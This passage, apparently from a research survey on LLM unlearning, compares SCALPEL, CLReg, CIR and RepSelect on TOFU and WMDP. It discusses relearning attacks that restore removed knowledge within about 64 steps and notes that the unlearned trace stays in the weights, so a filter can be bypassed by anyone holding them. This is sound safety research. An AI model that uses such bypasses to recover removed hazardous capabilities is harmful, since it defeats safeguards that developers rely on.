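where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A feature that isn't active on a text has $z_q = 0$, so the text loses nothing along it. On TOFU, with three models of one to three billion parameters, SCALPEL was much more selective than ordinary autoencoders and about as good as RMU and Gradient Difference.

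SCALPEL's filter resembles the cut that Tang and Khanna suggested as a next step for CLReg, but it acts each time the model runs and doesn't change the weights. Zehavi and colleagues state that the trace in the weights remains, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. They don't compare SCALPEL with CLReg.

### No direct comparison with CIR or RepSelect

No independent team appears to have replicated CLReg's results, and nobody seems to have compared it with CIR or RepSelect. Sondej and Yang published CIR in September 2025, before CLReg appeared, but Tang and Khanna cite neither CIR nor RepSelect in their CLReg paper. Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five baselines, none of which is contrastive.

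The published figures don't allow a fair comparison of the three methods. All three were tested on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but Tang and Khanna used Zephyr-7B for that test and ran their relearning attack on TOFU's inserted facts instead. A fair comparison would use facts learned in pretraining, hold disruption equal and apply the same attack to every method.

CLReg could in principle be combined with one of the filters, since it changes the loss and they change the update, but the combination might not work well. CLReg pushes every forget text away from the retain texts, so much of its update may lie along directions that all forget texts share, which CIR removes. Changes along dominant directions were also the quickest to reverse in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. If CLReg's changes lie along those directions, that would help explain why its advantage was gone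 after 64 steps.
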